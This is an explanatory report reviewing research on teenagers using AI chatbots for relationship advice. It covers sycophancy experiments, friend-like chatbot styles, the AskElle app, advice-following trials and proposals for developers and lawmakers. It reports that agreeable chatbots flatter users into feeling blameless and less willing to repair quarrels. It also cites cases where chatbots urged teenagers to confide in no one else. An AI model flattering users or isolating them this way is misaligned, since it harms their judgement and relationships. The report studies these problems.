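In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts described on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. They also rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, taking the first step or changing their behaviour. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an agreeable or critical chatbot for eight rounds.

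The table shows how the people who received agreement differed from those who received criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

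The third experiment is the best guide to everyday life, and its effects were the smallest. People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot were about 10% less willing to repair it, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts. This is probably because they had firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Still, a drop of half a point is large for one short conversation.

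Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view, which may partly explain the difference. But the researchers didn't find out whether anyone in the third experiment later apologised to the real person.

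Everyone in these experiments received either agreement or criticism, so the results can't show whether agreement made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and their result was more reassuring. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with an agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured something different. They asked people how right they were and whether they would make amends, and someone can feel blameless without blaming anyone else. Still, the newer result suggests that part of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the benefits of criticism.

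Other research on agreeable chatbots is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who had talked to agreeable chatbots became more certain of their opinions and rated themselves more intelligent and empathetic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, even chatbots that the researchers made unusually sycophantic didn't push people towards more extreme choices.

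Whether an agreeable chatbot leaves a teenager worse off depends on what they would do without it. If Maya has a sensible sister who would ask about the twelve messages, talking to the chatbot instead could mean she misses some useful criticism. If she would otherwise have lain awake rehearsing her own side of the story, the chatbot may not leave her much worse off.

### Friends take sides too

A loyal friend might give Maya the same answer as the agreeable chatbot. In the second of the three experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but kept the wording the same. They detected no difference in how the reply affected people's judgements. Agreement from a friend may therefore do as much harm as agreement from a chatbot.

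Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit, who have no friendship to protect and may enjoy telling people that they behaved badly. Teenagers' best friends presumably agree with them much more often than Reddit users do, but no published study seems to have compared how often chatbots and best friends agree with teenagers.

Agreeable chatbots offer validation, which people may want even more from their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 adults what they hoped for when they discussed a personal problem. The adults valued care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

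A chatbot's agreement may be more convincing than a friend's because the chatbot seems impartial. Maya knows that her best friend is on her side and may discount her support. But participants in the Cheng experiments often described agreeable chatbots as objective, fair or honest. In the second experiment, the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its agreement affected them. A teenager who sees a chatbot this way could take its support as a fair judgment that they are right.

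### What happens after three weeks

The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best test of whether repeated agreement by a chatbot changes how people feel about others. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user's behaviour might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

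People who used the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this smaller gap made other people seem less satisfying.

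This randomised experiment is the strongest evidence so far that agreeable chatbots teach poor relationship habits. Its result also fits the Arizona State researchers' prediction about teenagers getting used to constant approval. But a difference of 0.19 points is small, and the experimenters had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. They also compared two kinds of chatbot, so the result doesn't show that an agreeable chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

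A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues measured expectations rather than satisfaction, though after only one conversation. They asked 592 adults to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally discuss it with. After talking to an agreeable chatbot rather than a neutral one, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26). Both effects were larger when the person was a friend or relative than a romantic partner.

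It isn't clear whether teenagers would react more strongly than the adults did. They have had fewer close relationships, so a chatbot could have more influence on what they think is normal, but most of them also spend every school day with people who disagree with them. Adults with weaker social ties didn't show larger effects, which is some evidence against the idea that only isolated people are at risk. The adults also used a 2024 version of GPT-4o that kept no memory between conversations. A chatbot that remembers a relationship's history might seem more understanding, or it might notice that Maya has made the same accusation three times.

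Some people say that chatbots have taught them better habits. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), half of the participants said that AI helped them manage their relationships. One compared it to a tutor who guided him as he approached the woman who became his girlfriend, and another said it made her less harsh. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well on their own. If chatbots mainly taught people to depend on easy approval, one would expect their use to increase. These are the participants' own impressions, though, and nobody asked their partners.

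### How young teenagers respond to a chatbot that sounds like a friend

A chatbot might also give teenagers unrealistic expectations by sounding like a devoted friend, even if its advice is good. Developers have some choice over how it sounds. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts compared two replies to a message saying that the AI was easier to chat with than friends. The same model wrote both, acting as a friend in one and giving advice in the other.

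In *I am here for you*, Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang tested how 11- to 15-year-olds react to the two styles. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online and registered their plans in advance. Each child and parent read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project.

In the relational version, the chatbot says it hates what happened, cares and is always there to listen. It ends by telling the student, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, the chatbot points out that AI doesn't have feelings, explains that many students feel left out in such situations, and says that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident. The conversations are almost the same length, at 175 and 179 words. In both, the chatbot encourages the student to tell the group how they felt,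 and the student decides to try the next day.

Among the children who chose one or both chatbots, 66.8% preferred the relational one, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked them equally. These percentages exclude four children who weren't sure and 27 who didn't want to chat with either. With everyone included, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot. About 35 children preferred the transparent one, only slightly more than the 27 who wanted neither.

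Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% of those who made a choice preferred the relational chatbot for their child, and 28.8% preferred the transparent one. The parents' answer sheet called the chatbots a friendly "best-friend" and an honest "helper", while the children's sheet called them A and B. Some of the difference between parents and children may therefore come from the labels.

The children also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. Each p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two styles were really equal. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

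| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |

Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, but the averages don't support this very well. The average ratings differed more for helpfulness than for trust, yet only the trust difference was statistically significant. This may be because the researchers adjusted each comparison for whichever of age, gender and parents' education mattered to that rating. The helpfulness difference narrowly missed significance, which doesn't show that the two styles were equally helpful. The children probably found the relational chatbot somewhat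 more helpful, so a developer who switched to the transparent style might lose some of that benefit.

The children who preferred the relational chatbot had somewhat worse relationships. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6 on a scale where 50 is average and 10 is one standard deviation, compared with 51.9 for children who preferred the transparent chatbot and 50.7 for those who liked both. Their relationships with other children were rated about four points lower than among children who liked both chatbots, but not clearly lower than among those who preferred the transparent one.

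They were also more anxious than the children who preferred the transparent chatbot (51.3 compared with 44.9) and more stressed (55.8 compared with 51.6). The groups did not clearly differ in depression, and the differences in social isolation were too small to be reliable. Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did.

These results fit the compensation explanation, but most of these children weren't in serious trouble. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had anxiety close to the national average, while the small group who preferred the transparent one had unusually low anxiety. The study was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether poor relationships made the relational style more attractive.

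The experiment can't show what either style teaches. The children read about someone else's conversation instead of chatting themselves, and the survey took only about 15 minutes. Nobody asked them whether the caring chatbot had changed what they expected of their friends. They may have liked it the way people like a kind character in a story.

Sounding like a friend and taking the user's side are also separate problems. The relational chatbot sounded like a friend but still gave sensible advice about talking to the group. In the Cheng experiments, warm wording had no more effect on people's willingness to make amends than machine-like wording, and neither did believing the adviser was human. A rule against friend-like wording might stop a child from becoming attached to a chatbot, but it probably wouldn't stop the chatbot from telling Maya that Leo was entirely to blame.

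### Whether anyone's later relationships have suffered

There is hardly any evidence on whether the expectations people form with chatbots later damage their relationships with other people. Even teenagers' friendships with each other are only weakly linked to their adult relationships, so any damage from chatbots would be hard to detect without a large study lasting years.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded conversations that were only role-play, which left 114. Of these, 63.2% showed behaviour that can indicate emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or leaving important judgements to the AI. Signs of harm to users or their relationships appeared in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations.

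The difference between those two figures is a good reason not to treat every needy message as a sign of damage. But a chat log shows only what someone tells the chatbot. A woman who has become impatient with her husband may never mention it, though he would know. Many of the logs were also short. Among users with dated messages, half had histories covering less than about two and a half hours. Harm sometimes appeared alongside overreliance, but Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether one had caused the other.

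*Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* (Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes a teenager's bond with AI as psychologically real but unequal, because the AI can simulate care without having any. Fu and Zhao acknowledge that researchers still need to develop ways to measure this bond and test whether the idea is useful.

Carnegie Mellon University researchers are studying how such bonds develop. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that the team is particularly interested in general-purpose chatbots because people who start using them for other tasks often turn to them for emotional support within days. The researchers are reading court documents from cases where people allege that chatbots harmed them. They also plan to simulate conversations between chatbots and AI systems playing users, so that developers can look for dangerous patterns without exposing real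 people to them.

Court documents are one of the few sources that can show how a conversation went wrong over several months. But they only cover cases serious enough for somebody to sue, so they won't include a girl who has gradually become worse at apologising. Simulations could include quarrels like hers and show how often a chatbot takes her side, but they can't show how she then talks to her boyfriend.

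## Which teenagers might benefit, and how?

Teenagers who have nobody suitable to ask may gain the most from a chatbot's advice. The Arizona State researchers expect this, but it has not yet been shown. Young people like the advice, and some prefer it to advice from parents or professionals, but that is weak evidence that it helps them. In a large British trial, most adults followed a chatbot's personal advice, but two or three weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies. Rehearsing a difficult conversation looks more promising, because in one small experiment it changed how people behaved in a conflict with another person.

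A chatbot could help teenagers in four ways. If a 15-year-old's best friend has stopped speaking to her, it might give her useful advice about why friends withdraw, calm her down at midnight, let her practise what to say on Monday, or persuade her to say it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, she could feel so much calmer after the midnight conversation that she never speaks to her friend.

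### Teenagers with little other help

The case for the groups the Arizona State researchers named (rural, disabled and LGBTQIA+ teenagers, and those with little access to counselling) depends on what they would do without the chatbot. For a girl with a good school counsellor, a chatbot would have to match the counsellor. For a boy who lives two hours from the nearest one, it only has to be better than nothing, and mediocre advice might be. (It could also be worse than nothing, if it convinces him that everyone else is to blame.)

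Many teenagers go without mental health care. McBain and colleagues cite a finding that four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. In California, half of LGBTQ+ young people wanted mental health care and didn't get it, although 81% described their community as accepting, according to Axios' *LGBTQ+ youth face hurdles to care as politics mires mental health* (2025).

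In The Trevor Project's 2025 survey of more than 16,000 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24 in the United States, 60% said they had received some form of counselling in the past year. Some may have wanted more than they got, but being LGBTQ+ is a poor guide to whether a particular teenager has anyone to talk to.

Privacy may matter to these teenagers as much as the supply of counsellors. A boy who hasn't told his parents he is gay can't easily ask them about a boy he likes, or ask them to pay for a therapist. Alison Lee told the Center for the Developing Adolescent that the young people her team interviewed in December 2024 liked that AI didn't judge them and that asking it questions had no consequences.

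It's less clear that chatbots mainly reach people without other help. In the RAND survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, those who had recently talked to a clinician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. But only about a fifth of respondents had talked to a clinician, which implies that roughly 70% of those who asked a chatbot had not. Many of them presumably didn't need a clinician, so the 70% doesn't measure unmet need.

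We can learn little about rural teenagers from the same survey. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference in use between metropolitan and other areas, but only 22 of the users lived outside metropolitan areas, so the odds of use in metropolitan areas could plausibly be anywhere from about half to twice those elsewhere. The odds of asking at least monthly were more than five times as high for Black users as for White users, though this result comes from only 16 Black users. McBain and colleagues think Black users may ask more often because they have poorer access to professionals or feel that professionals don't respond to their needs.

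Disabled teenagers have very different problems from one another. A boy who uses a wheelchair may be unable to get into the house where the party is, while an autistic girl may be at the party but unsure whether a joke was making fun of her. Advice on reading people could help with her problem but not his. None of these surveys shows whether rural or disabled teenagers who use chatbots end up better off.

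Some evidence also suggests that people with the least support don't benefit the most. In Hu's study of Chinese vocational students, described earlier, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness mainly among those who already had supportive friends and family. Sharma, Vohra and Vowels (2026), in *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, reviewed 130 studies and concluded that people with mild or moderate mental health problems tend to benefit more than those with severe ones. The review didn't screen studies for quality, so this is a rough pattern. An isolated teenager could learn more from a chatbot than a popular teenager does and still have fewer chances to use what they learned.

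### Why a high rating doesn't show a better outcome

Of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 91.7% found it helpful, but only 25.0% chose "very helpful", while 66.7% chose "somewhat helpful". The only other option was "not helpful", so "somewhat helpful" could mean anything from a real insight to a pleasant distraction.

A teenager might give a good rating to advice that did nothing. People ask for help when they feel bad, and bad moods usually pass, so a girl who asked on Sunday night may credit the chatbot if she feels better by Tuesday. She may also have enjoyed hearing that she was right, and McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect flattery. The ratings also leave out her friend's opinion of the advice, which might have been different.

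Comparing teenagers' ratings of a chatbot's advice with their ratings of somebody else's is more informative than looking at the chatbot's ratings alone, because any tendency to be polite about advice should affect both. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* describes a randomised experiment with 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17. They read three realistic dating conflicts with advice from parents, from ChatGPT or Gemini, or from AskElle, an AI relationship-advice app. Then they rated how much the advice would help them cope, how likely they were to follow it and how much they trusted it.

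The AI advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents'. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average piece of AI advice would score higher than about 62% of the parents' advice, a clear but not overwhelming preference. Averaged over the three conflicts, AskElle did no better than the general-purpose chatbots. Participants preferred ChatGPT or Gemini when that was the first advice they saw, and strongly preferred AskElle when it came third. The researchers infer that generic advice would become less appealing with repeated use, but three answers in one experiment are weak evidence about months of use.

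The analysis of the wording is more useful than the scores. Parents tended to play down the teenagers' feelings and treat their problems as temporary. The general-purpose chatbots were too affirming, and sometimes reinforced an extreme view of the situation. The best answers acknowledged the feeling, questioned the interpretation and offered clear steps with example wording. An answer to a boy whose girlfriend hasn't replied all evening might acknowledge that her silence hurts, point out that she could be out with her family, and suggest a message to send in the morning.

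The experiment left out friends, the people teenagers ask most. According to its abstract, 74% of adolescents turn to friends about romantic problems and 69% to parents, so a comparison with friends would have been at least as informative. The three ratings also may not be three separate successes, because one good impression can raise them all. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, people who were more satisfied with AI advice also considered the model more reliable and more helpful.

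Professionals don't necessarily do better than parents in such comparisons. Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026), in *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, cite a study in which 123 adolescents compared answers from ChatGPT with answers from mental health professionals. The adolescents were more likely to recommend ChatGPT's answers, which they found more precise, better structured and friendlier. Sharma and colleagues report that people have also rated AI replies about relationships as more empathic and helpful than replies from human relationship experts. Therapists usually want to ask questions before answering, so comparing single written replies may put them at a disadvantage.

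Expert judges should be harder to sway with flattery, since the advice isn't about them. Sharma and colleagues found that qualified relationship therapists rated single chatbot sessions highly for empathy, listening and exploration. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit advice for effectiveness and warmth. The older GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so newer models don't always give advice that experts prefer.

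These experts' judgments about whether advice was sensible are evidence for the first of the four benefits, but the experts couldn't tell what happened to anyone who took the advice.

### What happened to adults who followed the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Eight groups discussed a personal issue to do with health, careers or relationships, and the researchers varied how the chatbot advised them. A ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later.

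By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The share was 77.7% when the chatbot had access to personal details, such as people's answers to earlier questions, and 73.6% when it did not. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and younger adults were more likely than older ones to follow the chatbot's advice.

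The advice did not make them happier than the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less enjoyable than talking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02 on a combined score, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may simply be more ready to change something in their lives.

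The trial doesn't show whether a teenager with nobody else to ask would benefit from talking to an AI. Both groups talked to one, so Luettgau and colleagues can't say whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being may also be the wrong thing to measure. Good advice might lead a girl to apologise and keep a friend without noticeably raising her score on a well-being questionnaire three weeks later.

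Because so many participants followed the chatbot's advice, its quality matters more, whether or not it improves their mood. The advice in this trial seems to have been good, since only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. But a separate program checked every message and replaced the harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. The conversations were also short, and few of these adults were in crisis.

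### Whether relief lasts

A chatbot's comfort may wear off as people get used to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users. The chatbot lifted their mood at first, but the effect shrank with repeated conversations, and their emotional and social health did not measurably improve. Participants who discussed emotional issues ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, though the difference, 0.06 standard deviations, was too small for most people to notice.

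An app built for the purpose did better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, which combines a chatbot called Sunnie with short well-being activities, rewards and a weekly summary of the user's moods. American college students who had the app reported more positive mood and a larger drop in loneliness than the control group. The conversations with Sunnie may not have caused these improvements, since a breathing exercise or a prompt to call someone could have helped without them. A teenager who types a complaint into ChatGPT doesn't get Flourish's activities, rewards or mood summaries.

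There is very little research on younger users. Høgsdal and colleagues searched for studies of generative AI in mental health apps for people aged 11 to 24 and found five. Only one involved mainly school-age participants, 116 students aged 10 to 18 who used an app called Alongside. Its researchers followed the students for up to three months but had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the app or would have happened anyway.

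Another of the five studies comes closer to comparing a chatbot with no help, which is the comparison that matters for teenagers who have none. It randomly assigned 657 young people in China, aged about 20 on average, to use a companion chatbot or wait for access to it. A waiting list is a reasonable stand-in for having no help, though having to wait may make people feel worse. Høgsdal and colleagues consider the findings on depression, anxiety and distress across these studies promising, but this trial met only two of their five quality criteria. None of the five studies measured harm systematically, so it is not very reassuring that they reported none.

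### Practising a difficult conversation

Children who struggle socially are somewhat more likely to practise with AI. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 47% of AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills. The share was 42% among those who found it a little hard and 37% among those who didn't find it hard at all. The children with the most to learn seem interested, but the survey didn't measure whether practice improved their conversations with people.

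To find that out, researchers have to watch people deal with another person afterwards. Shaikh and Chai (2023) did this with 40 participants in *Rehearsal*. Some practised with a simulated conflict and others studied lecture material, both based on a theory that distinguishes between appeals to interests (what each side needs), rights (who is entitled to what) and power (threats and pressure). The simulation also showed users other ways they could have responded. For example, a girl who had threatened to tell everyone her friend's secret might see how the friend would have reacted if she had explained why she was hurt instead.

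Each participant then argued with a person who was working with the researchers, this time without help from the AI. Compared with the lecture group, those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive tactics that escalate a conflict, and twice as many cooperative ones. This is a large effect on behaviour rather than opinions. But the experiment was small, and Shaikh and Chai don't describe the participants as teenagers. An argument with a stranger soon after training is also easier to handle than one with a boyfriend two months later.

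Practice without feedback may not be enough. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) tested 94 novice counsellors in a 75-minute session with simulated patients. Half also received structured AI feedback on their responses. The counsellors who only practised became less empathetic and stayed too focused on offering solutions, while those who received feedback learned to listen and did not lose empathy. A teenager who asks a general-purpose chatbot to play an angry friend may therefore keep repeating the same mistake, particularly if the chatbot drops the anger too easily.

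Autistic teenagers may benefit, because many want explicit practice in things that others pick up informally. Much of the research so far has used robots instead of chatbots. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a review, included five studies, most of them with humanoid robots in structured therapy or lessons. In a trial described in *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, researchers randomly assigned 73 autistic children to therapy with a robot, the same therapy without one, or standard care. The children who had the robot improved most in social communication. But they used it as part of a therapy programme, and a 16-year-old using a chatbot alone doesn't have that support.

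Even social-skills training designed by specialists may not outperform another programme. *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version* compared a well-known programme for autistic adolescents with another programme, using data on 106 participants. The researchers scored the adolescents' behaviour in conversations. Both groups got better at starting a conversation, but the well-known programme had no significant advantage on the main measures. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have concluded from that improvement that the well-known programme worked. Testing a chatbot that offers practice would require a comparison at least this demanding.

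Rehearsal carries a particular risk for socially anxious teenagers, who might use it to put off the real conversation. A boy who is afraid to ask a classmate to a dance could use a practice conversation to get ready, or he could practise every night and keep telling himself he is not ready. The chatbot's usage figures would not show which he was doing. These trials do not show which is more common, because none recruited teenagers for social anxiety.

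### AskElle

Elle Liemandt, a student in Austin, Texas, created AskElle, an app intended to help teenagers go from practice to real meetings. Her TikTok summaries of psychology research on dating had attracted a large following, and teenagers were sending her hundreds of messages a day asking for advice. The app answers such questions through an avatar that looks like her. Liemandt says it uses the same kind of model as ChatGPT, with different instructions and additional training.

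In her account, when a boy wants to ask a girl out, the app first asks what he is afraid of, rather than suggesting he add her on Snapchat. He may dread losing her or what his friends will say. The app then offers "rejection training" and lets him practise holding a conversation, then listening, then building on what the other person says, and eventually reading facial expressions. It is supposed to send anyone in a toxic relationship to a trusted adult. A user who does well should eventually stop needing it.

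This is close to what the Arizona State researchers hope for from a well-designed chatbot. Most of the evidence that it works is messages from users, such as one who had asked a crush to prom. Liemandt acknowledged "a little bit of selection bias" because she made the app. Teenagers it didn't help have little reason to write to her, and some of those who succeeded would have asked anyway. The experiment with 404 adolescents tested only what they thought of AskElle's written advice, not the practice.

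Liemandt also has a financial interest in the app. Her profile on the website of Alpha High School, where she studied, quotes her as aiming for millions of student users and "generating 1 billion dollars". AE Studio, which helped develop the app, advertises that it built a "robust monetization system" and added game-like features. The App Store listing for *AskElle AI* includes in-app purchases, anonymous matching with a crush and a leaderboard for matchmakers. The leaderboard gives users a reason to keep coming back, which fits poorly with the aim of making the app unnecessary. The app is also rated 17+, although Liemandt was already promoting it as a dating coach for teenagers when she was 15.

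Her figures also need some caution. In an interview with the Center for the Developing Adolescent, she recalled almost 100,000 downloads "instantly" after the release. Prequel's *This savvy teen is creating a safe dating app*, written when she was 15, gives the number as "over 2,500". She may have been thinking of a later version. Downloads also don't measure how many users went on to speak to anyone.

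### Whether chatbots send teenagers back to people

General-purpose chatbots sometimes direct young users to other help. Among children in the Common Sense Media survey who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where they could get support for their mental health, rising to 48% among those who felt lonely at least some of the time. Not every child who discusses a problem needs that information, but more than half of the lonely children had never received it, and the survey didn't establish how many of the rest used it.

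A chatbot can also discourage human contact. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Brain & Life that in some of the cases that ended in tragedy, the chatbot encouraged teenagers not to talk to anyone else and presented itself as the only one they could trust. These cases can't show how often this happens, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot will encourage human contact just because it seems kind.

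Some teenagers think talking to AI makes it easier to talk to people. In the Rithm Project's November 2025 survey, young people who had used AI to sort out their feelings often reported that they understood their emotions better or felt more prepared to discuss them with people in their lives. Feeling prepared is a sensible first step, but researchers could quite easily ask a week later whether the conversation happened, and ask the other person how it went.

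## What could developers, schools and lawmakers change?

Developers could probably do the most good by designing chatbots to flatter teenagers less and encourage them to talk to the people they are asking about. That would address both of the Arizona State researchers' worries and still leave advice available to teenagers who have nobody else to ask. Lawmakers have concentrated on self-harm and sexual content, though California has also passed limits on flattery and daily use that start in July 2027. Schools can give teenagers more practice dealing with each other. No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these measures leads teenagers to talk to people more.

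Measures serve different purposes, and one that makes chatbots safer may not help teenagers learn to handle relationships. A chatbot that refuses sexual role-play and gives out a suicide hotline number is safer than one that doesn't, but it could still tell a girl every evening that her friends are to blame. A measure may also take something away from teenagers who benefit from chatbots.

### Making chatbots less like friends

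Developers can choose how much a chatbot resembles a friend. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) describes a range from tool-like to relationship-like behaviour, and argues that where a chatbot falls on it matters more than whether a company markets the product as a companion. A chatbot becomes more relationship-like when it claims to have feelings, invents a past, presents itself as a loyal friend or rewards the user with approval.

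The idea comes from consultations with companies and experts, a two-day workshop and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. At the workshop, people from technology companies, child-safety organisations and universities wrote different replies to the same message. In one example, a teenager has fought with a best friend who gets jealous of the teenager's other friends. The relationship-like and tool-like replies both suggest talking when everyone is calm, offer the same wording and recommend a clear boundary if the jealousy continues. But in the relationship-like reply, the chatbot also claims that it "went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and ends with "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send." The tool-like reply ends by suggesting that the teenager talk to a trusted adult.

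Participants consistently considered the relationship-like version riskier. Neugnot-Cerioli presents the two replies as the same advice with a different pull on the teenager, but only the tool-like reply mentions another person who could help. That difference may matter more than the invented past in whether the chatbot displaces other people. A chatbot could send the teenager to an aunt, or ask for a report on every message, whether its tone was warm or cold. The exercise also recorded experts' opinions of replies they had written themselves, so it can't show how teenagers would react to either version.

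The participants agreed on seven limits for chatbots used by under-18s. Mainly to prevent displacement, chatbots shouldn't encourage exclusivity or discourage teenagers from leaving. To prevent harmful learning, they shouldn't agree so consistently that a teenager stops reflecting, and they should be cautious when they have little information about a situation, as in most quarrels. The other three limits cover sexual or romantic role-play, pretending to be human and weak responses to self-harm. Participants didn't agree on how warm a chatbot should sound, because warmth might persuade one teenager to seek help and make another more dependent.

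Thao Ha contributed to the work, so this agreement isn't independent support for the Arizona State researchers' warning. Pilyoung Kim, who ran the experiment on chatbot style, also contributed.

Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker made a similar proposal in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026. They want developers to limit human-likeness carefully in products for minors, and to use rapport only where it serves a specific goal, such as tutoring or therapy. The human-like features they describe include remarks like "I can tell you're sad" and the three dots that make a chatbot look as if it is typing.

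Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner affects how attached users become. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that in the month-long experiment with a relationship-seeking chatbot described earlier, adults who received more relational replies showed increasing signs of attachment and came to see the chatbot as a companion rather than a tool. The experiment doesn't show which cues matter, so the typing dots may be harmless.

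A less friendly chatbot might put off some of the teenagers who need help. Most of the children in Kim's experiment preferred the friend-like chatbot, and a lonely boy who dislikes the less friendly version might switch to a less carefully designed one instead of talking to a person. Developers would also have to make the chatbot agree with users less, which is a separate change.

Developers could also make chatbots guide teenagers through a problem instead of solving it for them, as some tutoring software does. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a large experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with AI. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. An AI tutor that gave hints reduced this harm. Apologising is very different from mathematics, but a chatbot that asks a boy what he is sorry for will probably teach him more than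 one that writes the apology.

### What redirecting a teenager could look like

The simplest way to redirect a teenager is to add "talk to a trusted adult" to the end of a reply, where it is easy to ignore. Suppose Maya, from the invented quarrel earlier, comes back the next day and asks the chatbot to write a message to Leo. A more useful reply might be:

> It sounds as if that evening really hurt. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you who was right. What do you most want Leo to understand? If you can put it in one sentence, we can think about how it might sound to him. It may then go better if you tell him in person. If that feels hard, could your sister help you work out how to start?

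Maya still has to decide what upset her and put it into words. She also has a conversation to prepare for, and someone she knows could help. If the chatbot then asked her to come back and describe everything Leo said, it would undo some of the benefit.

The same reply would be dangerous if Leo had threatened her. Other teenagers might be safer with a helpline or a school counsellor than with their parents, so a chatbot should find out who a teenager trusts before suggesting anyone. If the teenager trusts nobody, the chatbot should still give them an answer that night.

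Teenagers will also refuse redirection, and such refusals made chatbots without special instructions do worse in the SAFE-Teen tests. A developer could test redirection on real users by randomly giving some of them replies like the one to Maya, then asking a week later whether they had spoken to the person.

### What companies have changed

OpenAI now has a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company promises stronger safety protections, features to promote healthy use and more controls for parents. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

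OpenAI has also adopted principles for how its models should treat under-18s, after seeking input from outside experts including the American Psychological Association. One commits the company to encouraging offline relationships, which addresses the worry that chatbots will displace them. But having the principle doesn't show that ChatGPT follows it. OpenAI could publish how often ChatGPT suggests talking to a person when teenagers complain about their friends, and how often it simply agrees with them.

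Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 in November 2025. In *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, the family doctor Blashki (2025) welcomed this but warned that the same problems would return under another name without clear standards, education and accountability.

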